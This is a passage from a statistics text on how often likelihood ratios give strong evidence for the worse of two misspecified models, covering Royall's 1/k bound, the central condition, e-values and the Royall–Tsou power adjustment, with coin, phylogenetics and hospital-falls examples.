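As n grows, α′ approaches 1 if ΔK is smaller than K12 and zero if ΔK is larger. With a true value of 0.85, for example, ΔK is 0.241, and a large study almost never rejects model 1. Dennis and colleagues write that the example "should give pause to all science", and they regard α′ as the test's real Type 1 error rate.

A defender of the test can reply that it made no Type 1 error, because Neyman and Pearson define that error as rejecting a true hypothesis, and model 1 is false. On this view, 0.999 is the test's power to detect that model 1 is wrong, and 500 trials are plenty to distinguish a success probability of 0.65 from 0.75. The mistake is accepting model 2, and a second test, with model 2 as the null hypothesis, would reject that model too. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, a study of Bayesian methods for evolutionary trees, Yang and Zhu (2018)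 make a similar point about David Cox's test for separate models, which takes each model in turn as the null hypothesis. They expect it to reject all the models when all are equally wrong.

The econometrician Aris Spanos would also object to naming only two values. Spanos (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing 1*, explains that Neyman and Pearson divided the whole range of parameter values between the two hypotheses. Spanos (2024), in *On Frequentist Testing*, applies this to a probability, where the range is every value between 0 and 1. The hypotheses would then be "at least 0.75" and "below 0.75", and rejecting the first would be correct. Mayo's severity leads to the same conclusion. After 325 successes, the true claim that the success probability is below 0.75 has a severity very close to 1. An investigator would be badly wrong to assign that severity to model 2.

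Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the one-sided test keeps its advertised error rates in this example. They reply that widening the hypotheses removed the misspecification, because one of them now includes the true value. The problem can return if the data are not binomial, for example if the success probability varies between groups of trials and the total varies more than a binomial model allows.

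The defence succeeds for a single success probability, because we can easily widen the hypotheses until one must be true. It is harder to apply to two rival theories of how an ecosystem works, because nobody can list all the alternatives. The criticism is a fair warning against the common habit of rejecting a null model and then adopting the alternative. The likelihood ratio shows which model is closer to the truth, and a pair of tests can show that both are false, so neither method can replace the other.

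The error also comes from the cutoff rather than the decision to test. The conventional test fails because it moves the cutoff to keep the error rate at 5% under a model that isn't true. A rule that simply chose the model with the higher likelihood would pick the farther model in about 19% of studies with 500 trials, a share that would go to zero as the sample grew.

### Two equally wrong models

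All the guarantees so far require ΔK to differ from zero. Yang and Zhu use a fair coin to examine the case where it equals zero. One model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6, so the two are equally wrong. Each head adds 0.405 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of 0.6, and each tail subtracts the same amount.

The ratio has no average drift in either direction, but it does not stay near 1. After n tosses the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.405√n, which grows without limit, while the range that counts as weak evidence stays between −log k and log k. W′ therefore goes to zero. The probability of strong evidence for each model is

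Φ(−(log k)/(σg√n)),

which rises towards one half. With enough tosses, the data are practically certain to give strong evidence for one model or the other, and which one it is depends on chance. This happens only if the two models make different predictions. If they were the same distribution, every contribution would be zero and the ratio would always be 1.

Yang and Zhu give each model a prior probability of one half. A posterior probability above 0.99 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio above 99, and they calculate how often neither model reaches it:

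| Tosses | Probability that neither model's posterior exceeds 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.272 |
| 10,000 | 0.088 |
| 100,000 | 0.028 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.009 |

Even an ordinary result can give an enormous ratio. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 516 times in 1,000 tosses, which is only about one standard deviation above the average. Heads outnumber tails by 32, so the likelihood ratio in favour of 0.6 over 0.4 is 1.5 to the power 32, or about 430,000. If the tossing continues, the favoured model keeps changing. Huggins and Miller (2020) note in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* that a model's posterior probability may swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 indefinitely.

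This isn't obviously an error. The ratio compares the two hypotheses correctly, because 516 heads are 430,000 times as probable under 0.6 as under 0.4. The evidence also isn't misleading by the definition above, since neither model is worse than the other. Dennis and colleagues say that a probability of one half "seems distressing", but they consider it sensible because it arises only when the models are equally good. Yang and Zhu mention the view that the user is at fault for leaving the true model out of the comparison. Including it would settle the matter here, because the same 516 heads favour a fair coin over 0.6 by a factor of about 1.1 million. But Yang and Zhu point out that extreme sensitivity to the choice of models is an undesirable property in a method, whoever is at fault.

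The ratio is correct, but it is an error to conclude from it that 0.6 is closer to the truth. In very large samples, someone who draws this kind of conclusion from every strong ratio will be wrong nearly every time the models are equally far from the truth. The data give reason for doubt, because the average contribution of a toss is 12.97/1,000 = 0.013 and its standard error is also 0.013. This is a good estimate of ΔK, since the true value of zero is only one standard error away. The log-likelihood ratio is 1,000 times this estimate, so its random error is also 1,000 times as large, and the fixed threshold takes no account of that error.

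To find out whether one model is closer, an investigator can test the hypothesis that ΔK is zero. *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses* (Vuong, 1989) develops such tests for many kinds of models. For two simple hypotheses, the test statistic is the average contribution divided by its standard error. Here it is 1.01, well below the 1.96 needed to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, even though the likelihood ratio is 430,000.

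### Nearly equal models

Two models are seldom exactly equally wrong, but a small difference between them has little effect until the sample is very large. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, the coin is again fair and the two models put the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6. The 0.42 model is closer to the truth, with a ΔK of 0.0074 in its favour. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior probability of the 0.6 model still exceeds 0.99 in 14.8% of data sets, which is M′ with k = 99. M′ stays above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611, and Yang and Zhu conclude that the method becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable.

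They also report that the problem disappears when both models are wrong in the same direction. With 0.42 and 0.4, for example, the closer model wins easily. The formula for M′ shows why. Since 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from 0.5, ΔK is 0.0074 in both comparisons, but σg is 0.364 when the rival is 0.6 and 0.041 when it is 0.4. With 0.6 as the rival, a head counts heavily against 0.42 and a tail counts heavily for it, so the ratio swings widely. The models 0.42 and 0.4 make almost the same predictions, so each toss moves the ratio only slightly. With k = 99, M′ peaks at about 15% when the rival is 0.6 and is practically zero at every sample size when it is 0.4.

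A useful guide is the sample size at which the drift of the log-likelihood ratio equals its standard deviation, which is (σg/ΔK)². This is about 2,400 tosses for 0.42 against 0.6, and about 630 trials in the earlier example with a true value of 0.65. Well below this size, a comparison behaves much like one between equally wrong models. Huggins and Miller prove a general result for two simple models that are nearly equally wrong. In large samples, the posterior probability goes almost entirely to one model, and it goes to the closer one with probability

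Φ(√nΔK/σg).

At the sample size the guide gives, this is 0.84. The proposed remedy is to average the posterior over many resampled datasets.

Yang and Zhu studied the subject because Bayesian analyses of evolutionary trees so often report near certainty. The first such analysis, of five species of apes and 739 positions in their DNA, gave its preferred tree a posterior probability of 0.9999. Biologists have since found that changing the assumed model of DNA evolution, or the choice of species, can produce a conflicting tree with equally strong support, so some strongly supported trees must be wrong. One explanation is that the analyses treat positions in the DNA as independent when they are not, and so exaggerate the amount of information. That should make the problem worse for genes that code for proteins than for other DNA, but Yang and Zhu report that the evidence suggests the opposite.

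They attribute this to the unrealistic model of DNA evolution that comes with every tree, which makes all the candidates wrong by nearly the same amount. They tested this by simulating DNA that evolved at different rates at different positions and analysing it with a model that assumed a single rate. The true tree was only slightly closer to the simulated process than the two wrong trees were. With 1,000 positions, the analysis gave the true tree a probability below 1% in 8.3% of data sets, and gave a wrong tree a probability above 99% in 3.8%. With 10,000 positions, these figures rose to 25.0% and 16.6%. The analysis averages the likelihood over unknown branch lengths, so it doesn't compare simple hypotheses, but its errors rise with sample size as M′ does before its peak.

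Oelrich and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, also document the problem in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability went to one model although other measures of fit showed no large differences. Having many candidates increases the risk, because any of the wrong models might win by chance. Grünwald and van Ommen describe an earlier result for a problem with infinitely many candidates, in which most of the probability stays on bad models however much data accumulate, although the favoured model keeps changing.

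### Is Kullback-Leibler closeness what a scientist wants?

The difference between the models' Kullback-Leibler divergences measures how much better one predicts than the other, though few scientists set out to find the model with the smaller divergence. Suppose two forecasters, each using one of the models, give a probability for each new observation, and each scores the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. ΔK is the average amount by which the forecaster using model 1 outscores the other. This is a reasonable measure of success for an investigator who wants to predict more observations of the same kind.

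The divergence also indicates how much data it would take to show that a model is false. Shalizi (2026), in *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, recommends an index by Lindsay and Liu, which is essentially the sample size a test needs to detect that a model is false. The chance of failing to detect it shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, at a rate equal to the divergence. With a true success probability of 0.65, a one-sided 5% test has an even chance of rejecting 0.75 after about 51 trials and of rejecting 0.5 after about 30. These sample sizes are easier to interpret than divergences of 0.025 and 0.046, and they describe each model separately.

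A scientist with a narrower question may be misled, because the divergence depends on the whole distribution. Suppose a drug has no effect on average, and patients' changes in some measurement are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Model 1 has the correct mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 1. Model 2 has a mean of 1 and the correct standard deviation of 2. Model 2 is much closer to the truth, with a divergence of 0.125 compared with 0.807 for model 1. After ten patients, the average log-likelihood ratio corresponds to a factor of about 900 in favour of model 2. This result is not misleading by the definition of M′, but a physician who took it as evidence that the drug works would be wrong.

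Lartillot (2023), in *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, distinguishes testing hypotheses from finding the best approximation, and argues that the two aims may call for different methods. In the drug example, a physician testing whether the drug has an effect should not compare models that also differ in their standard deviations. Dennis and colleagues observe that ecologists often want to predict the effect of an intervention, such as more hunting, and that this depends on getting the mechanism right. Two models can give identical distributions for the data ecologists already have, so that ΔK is zero, and still disagree about the effect of more hunting.

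The divergence is also very sensitive to rare events. Suppose the true probabilities of three outcomes are 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. Model 1 gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and model 2 gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Model 1 is almost perfect for most purposes, but its divergence is infinite because it rules out something that can happen. The data will probably favour model 1 overwhelmingly for hundreds of observations, until the rare outcome occurs and reduces its likelihood to zero. Rejecting model 1 is right if the rare outcome is the failure of a dam, but if it is a typing error in the data, a measure that gives less weight to rare events would be better.

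Other measures of closeness can rank models differently, even in ordinary cases. A true success probability of 0.63 is nearer to 0.75 than to 0.5 on the number line, but by the Kullback-Leibler divergence 0.5 is slightly closer. Any such measure can define an evidence function, and Dennis and colleagues note that some of these are more robust against outliers than the likelihood ratio. But Lele proved that in large samples no other evidence function has a higher probability than the likelihood ratio of giving strong evidence for the closer model.

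## When the 1/k bound fails

When one of two simple hypotheses is true, the likelihood ratio of the false one to the true one averages 1, so it can't reach k often. When neither is true, the ratio of the worse model to the better one can average more than 1, and M′ can then exceed 1/k, though the bound still holds for some kinds of model error. For other kinds, an investigator who keeps collecting data will find 32-to-1 evidence for the worse model more than half the time.

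### The average ratio under the true process

Take again the success probabilities of 0.75 under model 1 and 0.5 under model 2, with a true value of 0.65. Model 1 is closer to the truth, so the evidence misleads when L2/L1 is large. Each success multiplies L2/L1 by 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.25 = 2. If model 1 were true, the average factor would be 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. With the actual success probability it is

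0.65 × 2/3 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.133.

The trials are independent, so the average of L2/L1 after n trials is 1.133 to the power n, which is 3.5 after ten trials and about 270,000 after a hundred. Markov's inequality still holds, but it only guarantees that M′ is at most this average divided by k. For k = 8, that bound exceeds 1 from the 17th trial on, so it no longer limits M′.

A few very improbable samples can account for most of a large average, so M′ may still be small. A typical sample of 100 trials has 65 successes and favours model 1 by a factor of 8. We have to calculate M′ itself to find out how often the evidence misleads.

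Small errors in the model also matter little in short studies. With a true value of 0.74, the expected likelihood ratio grows by a factor of 1.013 per trial and reaches 1.94 after 50 trials. For k = 8, Markov's inequality then limits M′ to 0.24 instead of 1/k = 0.125.

### How far M′ exceeds the bound

For k = 8, the normal approximation put the peak of M′ at 0.213. The peak is further above the bound at higher thresholds:

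| k | Trials at the peak | Highest M′ | 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99 | 0.213 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 143 | 0.169 | 0.050 |
| 32 | 165 | 0.152 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 330 | 0.073 | 0.001 |

The approximation is good enough for this purpose. With 100 trials and k = 8, the evidence is misleading if there are 61 or fewer successes, which has an exact binomial probability of 0.230. With 99 trials, the cutoff is 60 successes and the probability is 0.208. Both probabilities are well above the 1/k bound of 0.125.

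M′ also stays above the 1/k bound over a wide range of sample sizes. The range is about 16 to 610 trials for k = 8 and about 15 to 1,800 trials for k = 32.

Raising the threshold reduces the risk much less than it reduces the bound. Moving from k = 8 to k = 1,000 divides the bound by 125 but the peak of M′ by only 3. An investigator who requires a ratio of 1,000, believing this limits the risk to 1 in 1,000, can face a risk of 1 in 14.

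### A weaker bound

We can repair the proof by raising the ratio to a power. Let A(η) be the average under g of (f2/f1) to the power η, for a single observation. A(0) is 1, because anything to the power zero is 1. As η increases from zero, A(η) at first falls, because its slope at zero is the average of log(f2/f1), which is −ΔK. The curve bends upwards, so it can return to 1 only once. It normally does, provided that some possible observations favour model 2. In the example,

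0.65 × (2/3)^η + 0.35 × 2^η = 1

at η = 0.150. If the log-likelihood ratio were exactly normal, η would be 2ΔK/σg², which gives 0.153.

With this exponent, each new observation multiplies (L2/L1)^η by a factor that averages 1 under the true process. The martingale argument then works as before. Since L2/L1 reaches k exactly when (L2/L1)^η reaches k^η, the probability that L2/L1 ever reaches k is at most

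1/k^η.

If model 1 is true, η is 1 and this is the original bound.

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen interpret the exponent η by defining h(x) = g(x)(f2(x)/f1(x))^η. This is a probability distribution because (f2/f1)^η averages 1 under g. The weakened likelihood ratio (f2/f1)^η therefore equals h/g, which is an ordinary likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses, one of which, g, is true.

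In the example, h has a success probability of 0.612. Comparing 0.5 with 0.75 when the truth is 0.65 is therefore like comparing 0.612 with the true value of 0.65, except that the ratios are much larger. A ratio of 32 on the original scale is only 1.68 on the scale of h and g, and it would not be surprising for a false hypothesis to be ahead by that much.

### Stopping when satisfied

Suppose an investigator who prefers model 2 checks after every trial and stops as soon as L2/L1 reaches 32. If model 1 were true, the probability of ever reaching 32 would be at most 1/32. If the true value is 0.65, so that neither model is true, the upper bound on that probability rises to 32 to the power −0.150, or 0.594.

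The actual probability is not much lower. A failure only doubles the ratio, so the ratio is below 64 when it first passes 32. In samples that never pass 32, the ratio eventually falls towards zero because model 1 is closer, so only the samples that pass 32 contribute to the average of (L2/L1)^η. That average must equal 1, so the probability of passing 32 is 1 divided by the average of (L2/L1)^η among samples that pass 32, measured when they first pass it. This probability is between 64^−η and 32^−η, or between 0.535 and 0.594. For k = 8, the range is 0.66 to 0.73.

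A neutral investigator, who stops when the ratio reaches 32 in favour of either model, is misled less often, but the same argument shows that the study still ends with strong evidence for the worse model between 32% and 39% of the time. With a fixed sample size, the chance of misleading evidence at this threshold is never more than about 15%. So optional stopping does limited harm when one of the models is true, but it can be a serious problem when both are wrong.

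The investigator would need a threshold of 32^(1/η), or about ten billion, to reduce the risk of ever being misled to 1/32. Nobody could know this threshold in advance, because η depends on g.

### Why the direction of the error matters

For a true success probability p, the average factor for L2/L1 is 2 − 4p/3. This is at most 1 when p is 0.75 or more. Model 1 is the closer model whenever p is above 0.631, the value at which ΔK is zero. The following table covers several true values, and its last two columns give the limit on the probability of ever finding misleading evidence:

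| True success probability | Average factor per trial | η | Limit for k = 8 | Limit for k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1.147 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 0.65 | 1.133 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0.70 | 1.067 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 0.80 | 0.933 | 1.49 | 0.045 | 0.006 |

Model 1 is wrong by 0.05 in both the 0.70 and 0.80 rows. When the true value is 0.80, misleading evidence is rarer than it would be if model 1 were true, but when the true value is 0.70, the 1/k bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

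M′ can stay below 1/k even without the guarantee. At 0.70, in studies of a fixed size, M′ peaks at 0.057 for k = 8, well below the bound of 0.125. But because η is below 1, the true risk falls more slowly than 1/k as k rises, and it will exceed 1/k once k is high enough. For k = 1,000, the peak is about 0.002, twice the bound.

The same thing happens when p is below 0.631, where model 2 is closer to the truth and the misleading ratio is L1/L2. Its average factor is 0.5 + p, which is at most 1 only if p is 0.5 or less. The bound is therefore guaranteed only when the true p does not lie between the two models' values, 0.5 and 0.75.

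### The convexity condition

The reason is that a mixture of the two models matches the true success probability of 0.65, although neither model does on its own. Suppose that before each trial somebody chooses model 1 with probability 0.6 and model 2 with probability 0.4, and the chosen model generates the result. The success probability is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the truth is 0.80, no mixture matches it, because every mixture has a success probability between 0.5 and 0.75. The closest is 0.75, which is model 1 alone.

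This idea leads to a general condition. A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. If model 1 is the closest distribution to g in some convex set that also contains model 2, the average of f2/f1 under g is at most 1, and the 1/k bound holds. The proof is short:

1. For any t between 0 and 1, the mixture (1 − t)f1 + t·f2 belongs to the set, so it is no closer to g than f1 is.
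2. The average under g of the logarithm of the mixture divided by f1 is therefore zero or negative. That quotient equals 1 + t(f2/f1 − 1), so the average of log[1 + t(f2/f1 − 1)] is at most zero.
3. Divide by t and let t shrink towards zero. The logarithm of 1 + ty is approximately ty when t is small, so in the limit the average of f2/f1 − 1 is at most zero.

The converse also holds for two models. If f2/f1 averages at most 1, so does the ratio of any mixture of the two models to f1. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the logarithm of this ratio averages at most 0, and no mixture is closer to g than f1. Therefore f2/f1 averages at most 1 exactly when mixing some of f2 into f1 gets no closer to g.

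Suppose two models of normally distributed measurements both assume a standard deviation of 1, and only model 1 has the correct mean. If the true standard deviation is 2, mixing the models widens the distribution and can bring it closer to the truth, so the condition fails. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, mixing widens a distribution that is already too wide, and the bound holds.

In *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015) calculate that the exponent η in this case is 1 divided by the true variance, whatever the distance between the two means. With a true standard deviation of 2, η is 1/4, and the upper bound on the probability of ever finding 32-to-1 evidence for the wrong mean is 0.42. The 1/k bound would be about 0.03, so underestimating the noise removes most of the protection even when one of the models has the right mean.

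### The central condition

So far there have been only two models. With many candidates, an investigator would like one exponent that works for all of them. Van Erven and colleagues say that a set of models satisfies the central condition, for a given η, if it contains a model f* such that

the average under g of (f/f*)^η is at most 1 for every model f in the set.

Any model f* with this property is the closest one in the set to g. The condition holds with η = 1 if the set contains the true distribution, or if the set is convex, a result credited to a 1999 thesis by Li. If the condition holds for some η, it also holds for every smaller positive value. A single rival that requires a smaller η can therefore lower the exponent for the whole set.

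If two models that make different predictions tie for closest to the truth, the bound 1/k^η does not hold for any positive η. This agrees with the example, where η shrinks to zero and the bound rises to 1 as the truth approaches 0.631.

Van Erven and colleagues studied how quickly learning algorithms improve with more data and do not discuss Royall's question. But they note that, by Markov's inequality, the condition makes large deviations in favour of a worse model exponentially improbable, which is the property Royall needed. They also report that proofs about Bayesian methods with a correct model usually rely on the case η = 1 at some step without stating it. That step needs repair when the model is wrong.

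Many standard sets of models are not convex, meaning that averaging the probability densities of two models in the set can give a density outside it. Linear regression is an example, because a mixture of two normal distributions with different means is not normal, even though averaging two sets of coefficients gives another set of coefficients. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if some mixture of the models is closer to the truth than the best single model, and "benign" otherwise.

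In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment, which illustrates the bad kind, about half of the simulated data points are exactly zero in every variable. In the rest, the outcome depends on four predictors plus normal noise. The candidate models use up to 50 predictors. One has exactly the right coefficients, but all of them wrongly assume the same noise level at every data point. A standard Bayesian analysis puts most of its probability on models with far too many predictors, and it predicts badly until the sample is much larger than a correct model would require. When they make the noise constant, the same analysis works very well.

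In one run, after about 90 observations, the Bayesian mixture of models had a likelihood more than e^30 (about ten trillion) times that of the best single model. If the best single model were true, the 1/k bound would make this practically impossible. The mixture really is closer to the truth, because it can assign little noise to the points at zero, so the ratio isn't misleading evidence about the mixture. But each model in the mixture is much worse than the best single model, and an investigator who picks one of them will be misled.

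Some errors are too severe for any exponent η to correct. If the true distribution has heavy tails, so that the probability of extreme measurements falls only as a power of their size, a single outlier can produce overwhelming evidence for the wrong one of two normal means. The average of the likelihood ratio raised to the power η is then infinite for every positive η. M′ may still go to zero as the sample grows, but the risk of ever being misled falls more slowly than any power of k.

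### What this means for e-values

When an e-value is a likelihood ratio, its guarantee concerns only the hypothesis in the denominator, and Chugg and colleagues allow any distribution in the numerator. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that if both hypotheses are false but the alternative is farther from the truth than the null, the e-value drifts downwards and favours the null.

Model 1 is false in the coin-like example, so a defender of e-values could say that an e-value of 32 against it is a correct result. That defence works if the investigator wants to know whether model 1 is true, but not if they follow Royall's scheme and interpret a large ratio as evidence that model 2 is closer to the truth.

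A guarantee about closeness requires testing the hypothesis "this model is the closest one". *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (Dey, Martin and Williams, 2024) constructs e-values for such hypotheses. The method compares a candidate parameter value with estimates from earlier data, measures fit by any chosen loss function, and raises the resulting ratio to a power. If the central condition holds and the power is small enough, a ratio of k or more against the closest value has probability at most 1/k, and one version of the method allows optional stopping. The theorem doesn't specify how small the power must be. Dey and colleagues propose choosing it from the data, which controlled error rates in their simulations but lacks the same proof.

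When model 1 is true, lowering the exponent makes the evidence weaker than it needs to be, because (L2/L1)^0.15 averages only 0.983 per trial. *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (2026) describes a simulation method that, in the limit, divides such a ratio by its average under the null hypothesis, which recovers the lost strength. But that average is computed from model 1, whose accuracy is in doubt. If the true value is 0.65, the weakened ratio averages exactly 1 per trial, and dividing by 0.983 raises the average to 1.017, which removes the protection the exponent had provided.

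Another approach is to keep the e-value unchanged and estimate how far its average could exceed 1. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) does this for tests of whether one variable still matters once others are known, with HIV mutations and drug resistance as an example. These tests normally assume that the analyst knows how the tested variable depends on the others. If the average over the whole study is at most 1.2, the probability of reaching k at the end is at most 1.2/k, which weakens the bound only slightly. But an error repeated in every observation compounds, so an excess of 1% per observation multiplies the average by 2.7 after 100 observations and by about 21,000 after 1,000.

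## Adjusting a likelihood so that it misleads no more than a correct one

The exponent η, which limits misleading evidence when both models are wrong, depends on the unknown true process and on the particular pair of models. But many comparisons are between two values of a parameter in the same working model, such as two possible means for a count. For these, *Interpreting statistical evidence by using imperfect models* (Royall and Tsou, 2003) gives a different exponent that an investigator can estimate from the data. In large samples, a likelihood raised to this exponent misleads about as often as a correct model would. The method works only if the working model estimates the quantity the scientist asked about.

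### Does the model estimate the right quantity?

As data accumulate, the best-fitting parameter value converges to the value with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from g, which we can call the target. The likelihood ratio eventually favours the target over any other value by as large a factor as you like. If the target is not what the scientist wanted to know, more data therefore make the wrong answer look more certain. Baskurt and Strug recount that Royall and Tsou called the target the "object of inference" and required it to equal the "object of interest".

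The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts, meets this requirement when the question is about a mean. Its single parameter, θ, is both its mean and its variance. The log-likelihood of a count x is x log θ − θ, plus a term that doesn't involve θ. If the counts have true mean μ, whether or not they are Poisson, this averages μ log θ − θ, which is highest at θ = μ. *Topics in Likelihood Inference* (Reid, 2022) gives a similar example for continuous measurements, in which fitting an exponential model to log-normal data still gives the correct mean.

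Raising a likelihood ratio to a positive power changes its size but not which value it favours, so this adjustment can't correct a model that favours the wrong value. Suppose the data are exponential with a mean of 1, and the analyst fits a log-normal model to estimate that mean. The fitted model matches the mean and variance of the data's logarithms, which are −0.577 and 1.645. A log-normal distribution with those values has a mean of 1.28, so as the sample grows, the estimate approaches a value about 28% too high, whatever power is used.

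A model may also suit one question but not another. If counts have a mean of 1 but half of them are zero, a Poisson model gets the mean right but estimates the proportion of zeros as 0.37. *Likelihood with an incorrect model* (Breheny, 2025) fits a normal model to skewed data and gets the correct mean and variance but not the skewness. The analyst therefore has to check the target for each question, by algebra or simulation. *On the role of parameterization in models with a misspecified nuisance component* (Battey and Reid, 2024) studies when an estimate stays on target however wrong the rest of the model is.

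### Slope and curvature

Suppose the model passes this check. How often it misleads then depends on two averages over data from g, both taken at the target and for a single observation:

- a is the average curvature of the log-likelihood, that is, minus its second derivative.
- b is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood. Statisticians call the slope the score, and b measures how much it varies from one observation to the next.

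In a correct model a and b are equal, and both are the Fisher information. The second derivative of log f is f″/f − (f′/f)², where f′ and f″ are the first two derivatives of the probability f with respect to the parameter. If the data come from f, the average of f″/f is the sum of f″ over all outcomes, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 at every parameter value. Averaging both sides then gives −a = −b. If the data come from another distribution, the average of f″/f is generally not zero, so a and b can differ.

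Now compare the target with a rival value at a distance d from it. As in the derivation of the bump function, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the rival is approximately

dU − d²na/2,

where U is the sum of the slopes. U averages zero, because the average log-likelihood is flat at its peak, and its variance is nb. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore approximately normal with mean −d²na/2 and variance d²nb, and it misleads if it reaches log k. This gives

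M′ = Φ(−(log k)/(d√(nb)) − da√n/(2√b)).

As for a correct model, M′ peaks where the two terms inside the brackets are equal. Their product is now (a/b)(log k)/2 instead of (log k)/2, so the highest value of M′ is

Φ(−√(2(a/b) log k)).

For a correct model, a/b is 1 and this is the ordinary peak. If a/b is below 1, the slopes vary more than the curvature implies, and the peak is higher at every sample size.

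The remedy is to raise the likelihood ratio to the power a/b. This multiplies its logarithm by a/b, which changes the mean to −d²na²/(2b) and the variance to d²na²/b. The mean is now minus half the variance, as it is for a correct model, so M′ again follows the bump function.

An analyst can estimate a and b without knowing g. The estimate of a is the average curvature over the observations at the best-fitting parameter value, and the estimate of b is the average squared slope at the same value.

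### Counts that vary too much

Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson model allows, as Breheny notes in another lecture. For a Poisson working model, the slope at the target is x/μ − 1 and the curvature is x/μ². If the true variance is v, then a = 1/μ and b = v/μ², so a/b is μ/v, the mean divided by the variance. When the variance is twice the mean, a/b is 0.5.

| Variance divided by mean | a/b | Peak of M′, k = 8 | Peak of M′, k = 32 | A ratio of 32 becomes |
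|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.031 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.154 | 0.094 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.260 | 0.203 | 1.4 |

When the variance is twice the mean, the unadjusted ratio's peak probability of misleading evidence is about three and a half times too high for k = 8 and more than seven times too high for k = 32. When the variance is four times the mean, the peak is above 1/k at both thresholds.

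Suppose a hospital ward records an average of 5 falls a week over 30 weeks, with a variance of 10. Under the Poisson model, the likelihood ratio for a mean of 5 over a mean of 4 is

(5/4)^150 × e^(−30) = 32.2,

which just meets Royall's benchmark for strong evidence. The estimated power is 5/10 = 0.5, so the adjusted ratio is the square root of 32.2, or 5.7. This is weak evidence even by the lower benchmark of 8. If the two means were equally plausible beforehand, the unadjusted ratio would give a mean of 5 a probability of 0.97, and the adjusted ratio gives it 0.85.

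We can check the adjusted Poisson ratio against a negative binomial model, which has a second parameter that allows for the extra variation. If we set this parameter so that the variance is 10 when the mean is 5, the likelihood ratio for a mean of 5 over a mean of 4 is 6.4. The adjusted Poisson ratio is close to this, although the adjustment used only the mean and variance of the counts.

Raising the likelihood to the power 0.5 has the same effect on the evidence as halving the sample, so the 30 weeks of erratic counts provide about as much evidence as 15 weeks of Poisson counts. To have a 95% chance of strong evidence (k = 8) for the true mean when distinguishing 4 from 5, the ward would need about 82 weeks of Poisson counts, or about 164 weeks if the variance is twice the mean.

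Royall and Tsou prove that the adjusted likelihood never carries more information, on average, than the likelihood from a true model. The adjusted information per observation is a²/b, which for the Poisson model is 1/v. If the counts are negative binomial with a known second parameter, the true model also has information 1/v about the mean, so the adjusted Poisson likelihood loses nothing in large samples. Royall and Tsou show that this happens in some important examples, and that Bayesian posterior probabilities calculated from the adjusted likelihood are then also correct in large samples. In other cases the adjusted likelihood does lose information. In Breheny's example, the skewed data come from a gamma distribution with a variance of 4, and a normal working model estimates the mean about 12% less efficiently than the gamma model with its scale known.

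### The sandwich variance and regression

The factor a/b has a close relative that many applied researchers already use. If the model is correct, the variance of the estimate is about 1/(na). If it may be wrong, the variance is b/(na²). This second formula is known as the sandwich variance, because in the version for several parameters b stands between two copies of the inverse of a. Dividing the first variance by the second gives a/b, so

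a/b = (ordinary standard error / robust standard error)²,

where the robust standard error is the square root of the sandwich variance. On the ward, the ordinary standard error of the mean is 0.408 and the robust one is 0.577. The square of their ratio is 0.5, as before.

In *Statistical evidence for GLM regression parameters*, Blume, Su and colleagues (2007) extend the method to generalised linear models, which include linear, logistic and Poisson regression. They point out that standard software supplies the adjustment factor. They apply the method to simulated data and to rates of parasitic infection among adolescents in the Philippines. To isolate one coefficient, the analyst uses the profile likelihood, which gives each value of that coefficient the highest likelihood obtainable by varying the others. Royall and Tsou's adjustment also works for profile likelihoods.

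Each coefficient needs its own factor, a/b. Suppose two wards have the same mean number of falls and equally long records, but the variance equals the mean on the steady ward and is three times the mean on the erratic one. Then a/b is 1 (no adjustment) for the steady ward's mean, 1/3 for the erratic ward's mean, and 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5 for the ratio of the two means. Someone who compares hypotheses about both wards at once therefore can't raise the likelihood to the same power for every comparison.

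Shao and Guo (2025), in *Likelihood confidence intervals for misspecified Cox models*, derive the same rescaling for the Cox model, the usual regression model for the time until an event. They simulated 1,000 data sets from each of 12 processes that the working model misrepresented, for example by leaving out a relevant variable. The 95% intervals contained the target in 94.0% to 96.0% of samples of 50 people and 93.5% to 96.4% of samples of 100. A two-sided 95% interval consists of the values whose adjusted likelihood is within a factor of about 6.8 of the maximum, so this coverage is indirect evidence that the adjusted ratios behave as they should.

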